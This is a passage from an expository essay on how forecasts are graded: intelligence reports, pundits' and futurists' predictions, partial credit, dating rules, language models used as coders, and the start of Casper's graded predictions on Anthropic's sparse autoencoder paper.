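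The average error of the five scored events is 0.28. Without the violence item it would be 0.15, so one person's interpretation of "major" nearly doubles the average. The ratings also imply that outside actors were a major driver of violence in Iraq but not of its stability, which is hard to explain unless "major driver" meant something different each time.

The Turkish item is also faulty because the analysts wrote that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" the safe haven, and the coder turned this into a forecast that Turkey would do it. The three readers inferred 30%, 50% and 70%, perhaps because the analysts described a goal without saying whether Turkey would achieve it. The two raters then contradicted each other, and the item dropped out.

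### Results for fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine forecasts by Stratfor, three documents from Jane's (a publisher of military information), and the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates. These contained 237 events. Most of the readers could infer a probability for all but one of the events.

Three people read all 14 documents. All three gave a probability for 201 events, and the correlation between their answers was 0.702, where 1 would mean identical answers. They mostly agreed about which events the authors considered more likely, but some consistently gave higher probabilities than others, with one averaging 71% and another 62%. For the two National Intelligence Estimates, which six people read, the correlation was 0.623.

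Outcomes were harder to score than probabilities. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The researchers could assign an outcome to 187 events: 115 had happened and 72 had not. The other 50 received no score, so the results cover only the parts of the documents that were clear enough to grade.

The documents were well calibrated on those 187 events. The researchers rounded each inferred probability to the nearest 10%, compared each level with the share of events that had happened, and found a mean gap of 0.11. At the 90% level, for example, 41 of 51 events (80%) had happened. But the mean absolute error was 0.356, which looks poor for professional analysts, since answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5. Even the events that didn't happen had an average inferred probability of 52%.

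They trust the calibration result more, because authors choose which forecasts to publish. An author with limited space leaves out events that are almost certain or almost impossible, and tends to write about what will happen rather than what won't. In these documents, 61% of the inferred probabilities were between 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose an analyst makes 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts and publishes only the ten with a probability of about 75%. The expected error of those ten is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, slightly worse than the documents' 0.356, however well the analyst did on the other 90. Discrimination will be close to zero, because the published forecasts all have about the same probability.

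This is a good reason not to compare the error scores of authors who chose their own topics. Unlike the Brier score, absolute error also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an absolute error of 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%. The researchers chose absolute error because it is easy to understand, and did not claim that it encourages honest forecasts.

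Well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, as in Clara's case earlier. About 61% of the events happened, so a forecast of 61% for every event would have been perfectly calibrated. The documents were more informative than that. Their discrimination index was 0.066, or 28% of the variance in outcomes, while the experts in Tetlock's study reached roughly 20% at best. The difference may come from the questions, since Tetlock chose the ones his experts answered and the intelligence authors picked their own.

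The researchers also corrected for mistakes by the outcome raters. If each rater is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 0.79 implies a rater accuracy of a = 0.88. Raters' mistakes pull the observed share of events that happened towards 50%. For example, if 75% of a set of events happened and raters are 90% accurate, they will report that 70% happened (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). The researchers corrected for these mistakes, which raised the share for predictions at the 90% level from 80.4% to 84.2% but hardly changed the overall calibration.

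That correction works for mistakes about a clear fact, such as when a rater overlooks a news report. It is much less convincing for "major driver". Two raters who interpret "major" the same way will always agree, and the formula then gives them perfect accuracy even if the author meant something else. The calculation also uses only cases where both raters gave definite answers, which excludes the violence item and probably many other vague items.

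### The dispute over readers' own beliefs

For 11 of the 14 documents, readers inferred probabilities years after the events. They may have remembered what happened and unconsciously given higher probabilities to events that came true. To check, the team had readers judge three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 near the start of that year. The calibration gap was 0.13, compared with 0.15 for older Stratfor documents on similar topics, and the inferred probabilities were better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. So there was no sign that hindsight had improved the results.

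The check was fairly weak, because the two sets contained different forecasts. Readers gave 14 events in the 2011 document on Sudan an average probability of 7.5%, and none of them happened. One document with many confident, correct forecasts that events would not happen can make a small set look accurate, regardless of what the readers knew.

A later study raised the harder problem that readers may mistake their own beliefs for what a report implies. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 41 US intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. Participants used points to trade shares in possible events, and the price of a share served as the group's probability for that event. The researchers drew 99 questions from the reports, posted them on the market, and asked five experienced analysts to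 infer the probabilities the reports implied.

The researchers replaced the original wording of 71 questions with precise wording. In an example they invented, an intelligence report states with "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence. The matching market question asks whether a clash between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, with at least ten dead on each side. Traders can bet on that, but the report gives no probability for it, so the reader has to estimate how often "widespread violence" would include such a clash. The other 28 questions kept loose phrases such as "seek to confront". The average errors for the precise and loose questions were almost the same, 0.412 and 0.427, so the rewording was probably not the main source of error.

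Overall, the market had a mean absolute error of 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the inferred probabilities. The market had newer information, because the questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was smaller after long delays than after short ones, the opposite of what one would expect if newer information explained it. When the readers inferred probabilities again, taking recent events into account, the error fell only to 0.394.

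The reports were far less well calibrated than the 14 earlier documents. Only one of the 29 events with inferred probabilities of around 30% happened, and only about 18 of all 99 events did. Giving every event an 18% probability would have produced a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's 0.19 or the inferred forecasts' 0.25. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but both the traders and the readers clearly expected too many of the events to happen. Stastny and Lehner had no obvious explanation beyond the difficulty of the questions.

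The main dispute was over the order in which Stastny and Lehner questioned the readers. Each reader gave a personal probability for the event, read the report, inferred a probability from it, and then gave an updated personal probability. To test whether the first answer had influenced the inference, Stastny and Lehner checked how often the two fell on the same side of the average inference for that question. This should happen about half the time if there is no influence, but it happened 61% of the time, which they considered a small effect.

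David Mandel, a behavioural scientist who had graded Canadian intelligence reports by a different method, thought the bias was much larger. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), he doubted that people could put aside a number they had just written down, and noted that judges find it hard to ignore inadmissible evidence even when they know they should. In the same data, he found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' first personal probabilities and their inferences. Across the five readers, the accuracy of these two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.98.

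Mandel also compared the readers with the market. Their first personal forecasts, made alone before opening the report, had a Brier score of 0.194, about as good as the market's 0.188. After reading the report they reached 0.150. They did clearly worse only when they had to say what the report implied, scoring 0.252. He concluded that the inference task itself had probably added noise, and that the study couldn't show whether the market was more accurate than the reports.

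In a published reply, the two researchers argued that a correlation between readers' inferences and their personal beliefs is not enough to show bias. If someone predicts next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies out a weather website's forecast without bias, the two lists will still be strongly correlated, because both are higher in July than in January. The researchers proposed comparing one reader's inferences with another reader's beliefs, since any correlation between those must come from the events. This correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both numbers came from the same reader. The difference between the squares, 0.43² − 0.26² = 0.12, suggests that about 12% of the variation in the inferences was due to personal belief.

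This answers much of Mandel's objection. The same reply applies to the correlation of 0.98, because it comes from only five people who answered different sets of questions, and a reader who was given easy questions would score well on both tasks. But the 12% figure is also rough, because there was almost no correlation for some pairs of readers and more than 0.5 for others, and some pairs shared only a few dozen questions or fewer.

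The two also rejected the idea that a report contains a true probability for readers to recover. An author who wrote "fair chance" may have had no number in mind. On this view, the study measured how accurate the reports were as readers understood them, and if readers' beliefs influenced that understanding, that may be one reason the reports did poorly. This defence is sound if the aim is to find out how useful a report is to its readers, but not if the aim is to judge the authors as forecasters, because they shouldn't lose points for what a reader added.

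Both sides therefore accept that readers' beliefs have some influence, and the market's advantage over the reports' authors remains unproven. The strongest result, which holds however large the bias was, is that readers' inferences were 50 or more percentage points apart on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered. So on more than a quarter of these questions, experienced analysts who had read the same report could disagree about whether its authors thought an event unlikely or probable. Averaging 20% and 80% to get 50% would hide that disagreement, so anyone who uses the method should publish the spread as well as the average.

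Researchers could reduce the bias by never asking the same person both what they believe and what they infer from the report, or at least by asking for the inference first. Lehner's team recommended in 2012 that some readers should know little about the subject. Both precautions matter more for alignment, where the people who know enough to understand a claim usually have strong opinions about it. Mandel suggested a cleaner experiment, in which some analysts forecast with approved phrases such as "likely", others forecast with numbers, and all answer the same questions as the market.

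### A fixed table of words and numbers

In Canada, the analysts had supplied the numbers themselves. Alan Barnes, who ran a division of Middle East and Africa analysts in the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, introduced a set of probability terms with fixed numerical equivalents. Mandel explained in the magazine Policy Options that "very unlikely" meant 10% and "almost certain" meant 90%. Analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, partly to remind themselves what the words meant, but left them out of the versions they sent to government clients.

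The internal scale had nine values: 0, 10, 25, 40, 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100%. An analyst chose the value, and a manager reviewed it and had the final say. Mandel and Barnes could therefore use these values instead of relying on readers to guess what "very unlikely" meant. They still had to leave out many of the judgements in the reports.

| Judgements from March 2005 to December 2011 | Number |
|---|---|
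| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Unconditional forecasts with a number | 1,943 |
| Those that also had a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts in the main analysis | 1,514 |

The judgements outside the 2,315 unconditional forecasts were either explanations of past or current events or conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of all judgements. About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise to translate. Around 20% of those with a number had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes then removed 30 forecasts by teams and 18 with missing information, which left about 65% of the unconditional forecasts to grade.

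The graded forecasts were very accurate, with a Brier score of 0.074 and a discrimination index equal to 76% of the variance in outcomes. The analysts were underconfident, so events they called probable happened more often than they had forecast. Because the scale was fixed, Mandel and Barnes could correct this by changing a few values. They replaced 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%, and made similar changes at the lower end, which cut the typical calibration gap from about 13 percentage points to under 5. However, they tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, and they warned other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own records.

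These forecasts did much better than the documents Lehner's team graded, but the results aren't directly comparable. A page of a Canadian report typically contained several judgements, many of them presumably routine, whereas Stratfor's annual forecasts were short and focused on the hardest questions. The Canadian analysts also knew what probability they meant, while Lehner's readers had to infer it.

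Two experts from outside the division coded the outcomes. They worked on separate sets but shared 50 forecasts, on which they agreed 90% of the time. When an outcome was unclear, they could choose "partial occurrence", "partial nonoccurrence" or "unknown". Mandel and Barnes left these cases out of the main analysis, then added them back with a partial occurrence counted as 0.75, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial nonoccurrence as 0.25. This raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090.

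The codes make sense if an event can partly happen. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance that a government will "lose control of the north", and it loses about three-quarters of the territory. Coding the outcome as 0.75 gives a score of (0.9 − 0.75)² = 0.0225, which seems fair for a forecast that was mostly right.

For an unknown outcome, the code is too generous. If the event either happened or didn't, and the coder thinks both equally likely, the forecast of 90% really scores either 0.01 or 0.81, and the average of the two is 0.41. Entering 0.5 as the outcome gives only (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. In general, if q is the probability that the event happened and f is the forecast, the expected score is

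(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the partial codes leave out the second term. That term is 0.25 for an unknown outcome and about 0.19 for the other two codes. The strangest case is an analyst who gives 50% to an event so vague that nobody can tell whether it happened. This forecast gets a perfect score of 0.

Suppose the check included all 381 forecasts with unclear outcomes. They must then have scored about 0.15 each to raise the average from 0.074 to 0.090. Treating every partial code as uncertainty about a yes-or-no event, and restoring the missing term, would raise their scores to between 0.34 and 0.40 and the overall score to about 0.13 or 0.14. The forecasts would still be good, though clearly less so than 0.090 suggests.

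### Scoring uncodable forecasts at 0.5

Mandel and Barnes entered forecasts that used "could", "might" and similar words at 0.5, on the assumption that readers take these words to mean an even chance. With these forecasts included, the Brier score was 0.097. If all 372 of them had had clear outcomes, adding them to the other 1,514 would have given a score of about 0.109. The published score is lower, probably because some of the 372 were also vague about the event and so had no clear outcome to score.

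In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) tried to translate verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers for 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports. They could do this for 2,013. The other 1,609, or 44%, were uncodable, a much larger share than in their previous study.

The codable forecasts again had very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes also checked whether the analysts had simply chosen easy topics, and found that the reports' key judgements, which matter most to clients, were as accurate as the rest. But underconfidence is harder to interpret when researchers supply the numbers. If events that analysts call "likely" happen 90% of the time and the table converts "likely" to 75%, the analysts may have been too cautious, or 75% may be lower than what they meant.

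Mandel and Barnes tested whether the uncodable forecasts could overturn the result by assigning a probability of 0.5 to all 1,609 of them. The whole set still did much better than several guessing strategies, so the codable forecasts were good enough to outweigh a large number of uninformative ones. The test doesn't show whether the uncodable forecasts contained any useful information, because it treats each one as an admission of ignorance.

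If the codable forecasts had scored 0.074, as in the earlier study, and the uncodable ones had scored 0.25, as a forecast of 0.5 always does, the average for the whole set would be 0.56 × 0.074 + 0.44 × 0.25, or about 0.15. Analysts who made mediocre but clear forecasts throughout could get the same average, but a client could learn much more from the first set by ignoring the forecasts worded with "could". A grader should therefore report the share of uncodable forecasts separately.

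A fixed score also doesn't depend on how often the events happen. Analysts may use "could" mainly for dramatic events that they want to mention without predicting, such as a coup. If only 10% of those events happen, an analyst who had written "10%" each time would have scored 0.09, but the fixed score doesn't show how much better that clear forecast would have been. If half of them happen, 50% was the right number. Graders can find out which is true by counting the outcomes of the "could" forecasts separately, but only if the events are described clearly enough to tell whether they happened.

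Wark's survey found that readers don't all take "could" to mean 50%. Suppose half the readers infer 20% and the other half 80%. Their average is 50%, which matches the 0.5 rule. If the event happens, the first group scores 0.64 and the second 0.04, for an average of 0.34. If it doesn't happen, the groups swap scores and the average is the same. Whenever readers' probabilities average 50%, their mean score is 0.25 plus the variance of those probabilities, here 0.3² = 0.09. The 0.5 rule leaves out this additional error, which exists only because the analyst used a vague word.

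The rule also cannot distinguish an analyst who had no idea from one who privately thought the chance was 85% and preferred not to commit. An analyst who cares about the score has a reason to withhold such an estimate, even though it would be valuable to the client. A forecast of 85% gets a Brier score of 0.72 if the event doesn't happen, while "could", counted as 50%, never scores worse than 0.25. Dropping uncodable forecasts would be even more lenient, since the analyst could then avoid any penalty by using vague words for the difficult cases.

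Even the codable forecasts may be less accurate in practice than their scores suggest, because the clients never saw the table. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and reanalysed its data. It found that accuracy falls substantially if clients rely on their own interpretations of the probability words, and recommended that intelligence organisations print the numbers in the reports they send out.

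## Grading loose long-range claims by pundits and futurists

Columnists, talk-show guests and futurists address the general public, and they often give neither a probability nor a date for their predictions. Anyone who grades these predictions needs rules for filling in what is missing, and changing one rule can turn a mediocre record into a good one.

### Pundits and the coin flip

In 2011, five students at Hamilton College graded 26 politicians and commentators for *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues). They searched newspaper columns and transcripts of three Sunday talk shows from September 2007 to December 2008 for predictive words. They compiled a dictionary that rated these words from 1 (no chance of happening) through 3 (a hedge) to 5 (certain to happen). When they found a new word, each student proposed a rating and they used the average. They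 removed "would" from the dictionary because speakers mostly used it for hypothetical cases.

For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, two students independently coded each person, then discussed their results and agreed on a final list. They don't report how often they agreed before the discussion. They dropped untestable claims, such as Maureen Dowd's "Obama will never be at his best around Hillary", and conditional claims whose condition had failed. They don't say how many they dropped. The executive summary mentions 472 predictions, but the results for the 26 people add up to 436. The students also replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions, so they did not grade the vaguest speakers.

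Each person gained a point for leaning the right way, lost one for leaning the wrong way, and got nothing for a hedge:

score = 10 × (right − wrong) / all predictions

The economist Paul Krugman got 15 predictions right, one wrong and one hedged, for a score of 8.2. The columnist Cal Thomas got one right and 14 wrong, for a score of −8.7. The scoring treated "probably" and "will" the same, so it ignored much of the confidence that the students had coded.

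The students concluded that pundits as a group predict no better than a coin flip, and Hamilton College announced that anyone could match most of them by flipping a coin. That conclusion depends heavily on how hedges are counted. Of the 436 predictions, 229 were right, 130 were wrong and 77 were hedged. The students' coin-flip test counted hedges as failures, which makes the pundits right 53% of the time. Excluding hedges, they were right 64% of the time.

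The columnist George Will had 18 predictions right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged. Although he was right more often than wrong, the students classed him as significantly worse than a coin flip. They classed six people as significantly better than a coin flip and four as significantly worse. Leaving out the hedges and applying a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level makes nine people significantly better and two significantly worse.

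The students couldn't tell whether the other 16 people did better or worse than guessing, which doesn't show that those people were guessing. A pundit with ten predictions needed eight right to pass the students' test, and someone who is right 70% of the time would have only a 38% chance of passing.

The test also assumes that the predictions are independent. About two-thirds of them concerned the 2008 election, so a few results decided many predictions at once. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close ally of the losing candidate John McCain, got 27 wrong, partly because he repeatedly predicted, in different words, that McCain would win.

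### Grading predictions decades later

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made detailed predictions about 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stuart Armstrong was dissatisfied with the ratings of Kurzweil he had found online, so he began by grading ten random predictions about 2009 himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify (*Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013).

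He thought one person's judgement was too unreliable, so he asked for volunteers on two internet forums. He split the predictions into 172 statements. Eighteen people volunteered and nine graded statements, each in a different random order, according to the methods post for *Assessing Kurzweil*. If volunteers stop early, a random order spreads the missing grades over the whole list.

In a later round, volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions about 2019 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false, and used their intuition where the wording was ambiguous. They knew whose predictions they were grading, unlike the blind outcome raters in the intelligence studies. One forum member stayed out of the earlier project partly because he already had a mildly negative view of Kurzweil's record. Someone helping to run a similar check said most of the work was interpreting qualifiers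 like "ubiquitous" and "most".

Armstrong published the average grade and the standard deviation for each prediction about 2019, so readers can distinguish predictions that nobody could decide from those that split the graders between "true" and "false".

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong. Those for 2019 did much worse, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were strongly wrong.

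Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and critics had replied that futurists have a poor record. In 2022 he commissioned Arb Research to grade predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to grade people who had not become famous for being right, and these three were known mainly for their science fiction.

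Karnofsky describes the method in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and found predictions by searching for patterns in the text and by reading. Contractors helped score each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous/near miss. Arb dropped predictions with no bearing on technology, and Karnofsky ignored the few that looked less than 30 years ahead, which left 458 predictions. He gives no figure for agreement between scorers, but Arb published a spreadsheet with each claim's wording, target year and notes on the outcome, and offered readers $5 for every cell they got corrected.

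Readers disputed some of the grades. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The scorer marked this wrong, apparently taking it to mean space travel for large numbers of people. A forum critic pointed out that Heinlein wrote it eight years before the first satellite and may only have meant that people would go into space. Another prediction said that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The scorer accepted it because of autopilots and an air force command post, but the critic thought the prediction required a central computer that steers the planes.

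Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding ambiguous cases. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", though he admitted there was no clear benchmark. He argued that forecasts about advanced AI rest on more work than the writers' casual remarks, and that they deserve to be taken seriously even if they are only about as reliable as Asimov's.

He cites similar results for professional futurists. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* accurate, and two other studies put accuracy at 76% and 37%. He had read only the abstracts of those two, and noted that the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

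These percentages don't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague of Karnofsky's, read Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident in their forecasts and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. On his reading, their Brier score would be between 0.45 and 0.50, while a constant forecast of 45% would have scored about 0.25. Karnofsky chose not to code the three writers' confidence because he cared more about whether people can make interesting predictions that often come true. Someone deciding how far to trust a confident researcher needs to know both whether the researcher is overconfident and how often the researcher's interesting predictions come true.

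### Partly right

The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the year ahead, which its writers later grade themselves. In *The Calls We Got Right*, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions. Their hit rate is 48% (33/69) counting only full hits, or 57% (39.5/69) with half credit for partials.

Two other common rules are to leave ambiguous cases out of the calculation, as Karnofsky did, and to count anything partly right as right, as more generous graders do. The table shows the results of applying all four rules to the same grades.

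| Forecaster | Partials as misses | Partials left out | Half credit | Partials as hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | 48% | 59% | 57% | 67% |
| Asimov | 35% | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Clarke | 40% | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 28% | 32% | 34% | 39% |

Asimov's accuracy can therefore be about a third or more than half depending on the scoring rule, even when the judgments of his individual predictions stay the same. He also overtakes Clarke under the most generous rule. Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of H. G. Wells's predictions in a 1901 book were "at least partly" right. That figure is similarly generous because it includes partly right predictions, so it shouldn't be compared with a strict one.

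The gap widens when graders also disagree about the facts. In a widely repeated count, 86% of 147 predictions by Kurzweil were correct, including 12 that were off by a year or two. A blogger who went through the online list cited for that figure found that 7% were accurate. The same blogger objected to Karnofsky combining Kurzweil's "weakly true" predictions with his "true" ones, on the grounds that a prediction that is only weakly true is false as written.

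Arb's middle category covers both events that partly happened and outcomes the scorer couldn't settle. Half credit is too generous for the unsettled outcomes, as it was in the Canadian study. Separate labels for "partly happened" and "unclear" would let readers decide how much credit to give each.

Graders can also be generous in how they read a prediction, before anyone assigns partial credit. The State of AI Report counts as a success its prediction that more than $100 million would go to "dedicated AI alignment organisations" within a year. Its evidence is that Anthropic raised $450 million in May 2023 and said the money would support further safety research. A stricter grader could object that Anthropic also builds and sells AI models, and that nobody knows how much of the money went to alignment.

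### Several claims in one prediction

Many predictions are graded partial because they contain more than one claim. The State of AI Report forecast that local opposition to data centres would take the United States by storm and sway some of the 2026 midterm or gubernatorial elections. The 2026 report graded this partial because the opposition had become a major campaign issue but the November elections had not yet taken place. As two separate forecasts, the first would be a hit and the second would still be open.

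Grading each sentence separately raises the score of anyone who writes long, detailed predictions. Suppose a futurist describes a future household in five sentences, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. A grader who scores them separately will mark 80% correct on average. A grader who requires the whole description to be right has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of marking it correct. In a forum discussion of Kurzweil's record, one participant said that sentence-by-sentence grading would have improved Kurzweil's score, and another replied that Kurzweil's wider argument needed all the parts to be true together.

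A prediction with several parts can reasonably be graded part by part or as a whole. Grading each part shows how often an author's individual claims come true. But if a plan works only when every step succeeds, a list of mostly correct steps makes it look much safer than it is.

Splitting also gives more weight to topics that an author discusses at length. The columnist David Brooks scored 5.8 in the Hamilton study, which put him in the students' "good" category, for scores above 5. Seven of his 13 correct predictions came from one article about financial regulation. If those seven counted as one, his score would be 10 × (7 − 2)/13 = 3.8, which would put him in the students' "bad" category.

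### Predictions that were already obvious

Some of David Brooks's successful predictions were easy, such as his prediction that the government would introduce oversight of the economy after the financial crisis. Donaldson and colleagues noticed that several of their best performers had made similarly easy predictions, but didn't adjust the scores. Armstrong's volunteers had instructions to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was. Under both approaches, forecasters could improve their scores by predicting the obvious.

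Arb's scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if it was the expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on. Counting only the predictions rated 4 or 5 raises Asimov's success rate from 44% to 48% and Clarke's from 47% to 58%, but lowers Heinlein's from 32% to 6%, or one correct out of 17. Many of Heinlein's successes were easy predictions, such as his claim that nobody would invent time travel.

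The difficulty ratings are uncertain because people assigned them decades later, when they knew what had happened. A prediction that came true can look obvious in hindsight. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this highly enough for the "difficult" category and later lowered it to 3. Karnofsky disagreed and considered Clarke's prediction more impressive than any that kept a rating of 4.

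A record of what other people expected at the time would be better evidence. If 90% of researchers already expect developers to use a monitoring technique within two years, someone who predicts the same thing deserves little credit for being right.

| Graders | No date | Partly true | Several claims | Already obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton students | Recorded a time span in months | Yes-or-no outcome | Usually counted separately | Noted, but not adjusted for |
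| Armstrong's volunteers | Used the year the book described | Weakly true or weakly false | Split into statements | Ignored |
| Arb | Filled in the author's average | Ambiguous or near miss | Often split | Rated from 1 to 5 |
| State of AI Report | Forecasts cover the year ahead | Partial | One grade for the whole | No adjustment |

### Supplying a date

Most of the predictions Arb found had no clear date, so it generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. For example, if an author's dated predictions looked 40 years ahead on average, an undated one from 1950 would come due in 1990. If the predicted event happened in 1995, it would count against the author, even though the author never set a 1990 deadline.

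The average may also be misleading, because authors probably put dates on the events they feel surest about. To avoid this problem, Karnofsky reported a separate result for the 25 of 458 predictions that had a definite date, concerned only what technology could do, and had a difficulty of 4 or 5. In this group Asimov had five right, one wrong and four ambiguous. With so few predictions, his score depends heavily on how the ambiguous ones are counted. It is 83% if they are left out and 50% if they count as misses.

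Writers can spare graders guesswork by attaching dates to their predictions. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and said he would review them every year until 2050. He marked each event "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. Some events had both an earliest and a latest date. For example, he expected a major city to ban human-driven cars from a substantial area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031.

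A forecaster who gives two dates can be wrong in either direction, and Brooks used different colours for being too pessimistic and too optimistic. A "no earlier than" date alone cannot be proved wrong if the event never happens. Brooks wrote that US residents would be able to buy a flying car no earlier than 2036, and this will be correct even if nobody ever sells one. He recognised the problem and said he might eventually add another colour for events that still hadn't happened years after their earliest date.

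He also gave separate dates for the stages of some technologies. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Separate dates reduce the need for partial credit, because a demonstration without a product settles one forecast and leaves the others open. An alignment researcher could similarly give separate dates for a tool's first successful test, its first use on a model before release, and its routine use at several companies.

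Precise dates don't help if the event is vague. Brooks predicted that a "generally agreed upon 'next big thing'" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, without saying who would have to agree. He also didn't specify what counted as "driverless" until a year later, when he explained that a taxi service wouldn't qualify if a person was in the car as a safety driver or operated it remotely. The rule is sensible, but he should have published it with the prediction.

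Graders can also measure how fast events are moving compared with the forecast. This suits scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes one imagined course of AI development in dated stages. Suppose a forecaster expects a quantity to double every four months, and it actually doubles every six. After a year it has grown fourfold instead of eightfold. Progress has run at two-thirds of the predicted pace if graders count doublings, but at 43% if they count the amount gained, which is three times the starting value instead of seven. An event forecast for three years after the start would arrive after four and a half years by the first measure and after about seven by the second, so graders should choose the measure before they see the data.

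Grading a forecast by the pace of progress relative to what was predicted is more informative than a long list of narrowly missed deadlines, but it can also make the forecast impossible to fail. Karnofsky suggests that Kurzweil will look "pretty prescient, just on the early side" if this turns out to be the most important century. Almost any prediction of progress can be called early if there has been some progress. A forecaster could prevent this by stating in advance that a pace below, say, 50% of the predicted one would count as a failure. Predictions such as "interpretability will be crucial" can't be graded this way until someone chooses a quantity to measure.

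### Language models as coders

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could extract and score the predictions instead. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 to extract predictions related to technology from a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. He then had each prediction scored 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong.

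GPT-4o was inconsistent, finding between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article even though Spicer had chosen settings meant to make its output repeatable. The newer o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found between 12 and 17. Neither model is recent, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about current systems, but anyone using a newer model can repeat the check by running it several times on the same text.

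In the run that Spicer reports, the model extracted 15 predictions, which corresponded to 10 of Arb's 14. It gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb did, so it reproduced both the claim and the score for half of Arb's predictions. Ten is a very small sample, and seven matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The model missed two predictions about birth rates, perhaps because it didn't classify them as technological. It also missed predictions of a space station and a return to the Moon "in force", which Spicer thinks it merged with other predictions about space. It split one of Arb's predictions into several. How a model groups claims can therefore change an author's score even if it grades every outcome correctly.

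Spicer compared the model's grades with those of Arb's scorers, which were themselves open to dispute, so a mismatch isn't necessarily the model's mistake. He adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, and expected more examples to raise agreement to about 90%. To show that the gain was real, he would have to test the final instructions on articles he hadn't used while adjusting them. Having two people grade the same articles independently would also help, since a model can hardly be expected to agree with one person more often than a second person does.

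He considered a Brier score inappropriate for these predictions and doubted that the method would work as well on texts where the predictions are only implied. Most alignment forecasts are closer to that kind of text than to the article in which Asimov set out to describe the future.

Spicer had also told the model to make each prediction as specific as possible, and its versions were generally more specific than Arb's. This may be partly why the model graded more harshly, since a more specific claim is easier to get wrong. Rewording can also change what a prediction means. If a model turns "interpretability will be crucial" into "every leading developer will use interpretability tools before each release," the result can be graded, but it is no longer the original researcher's forecast. Bosse and colleagues avoided this problem when they had AI agents sharpen loose questions, because the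 agents had drafted the questions themselves.

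## Alignment predictions given probabilities in advance

A forecast that states precise events and probabilities before the results arrive doesn't have to be reworded later. On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made such a forecast about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to re-express a larger model's internal activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so people can see which concepts the model is using.

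Casper gave probabilities for ten things Anthropic's paper might contain. Anthropic published the paper on 21 May, and he graded his predictions the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024).

| Item | Probability | Happened, in Casper's judgement | Points for the paper | Casper's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checks of whether features look interpretable to people | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
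| 2. Changing the model's behaviour with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
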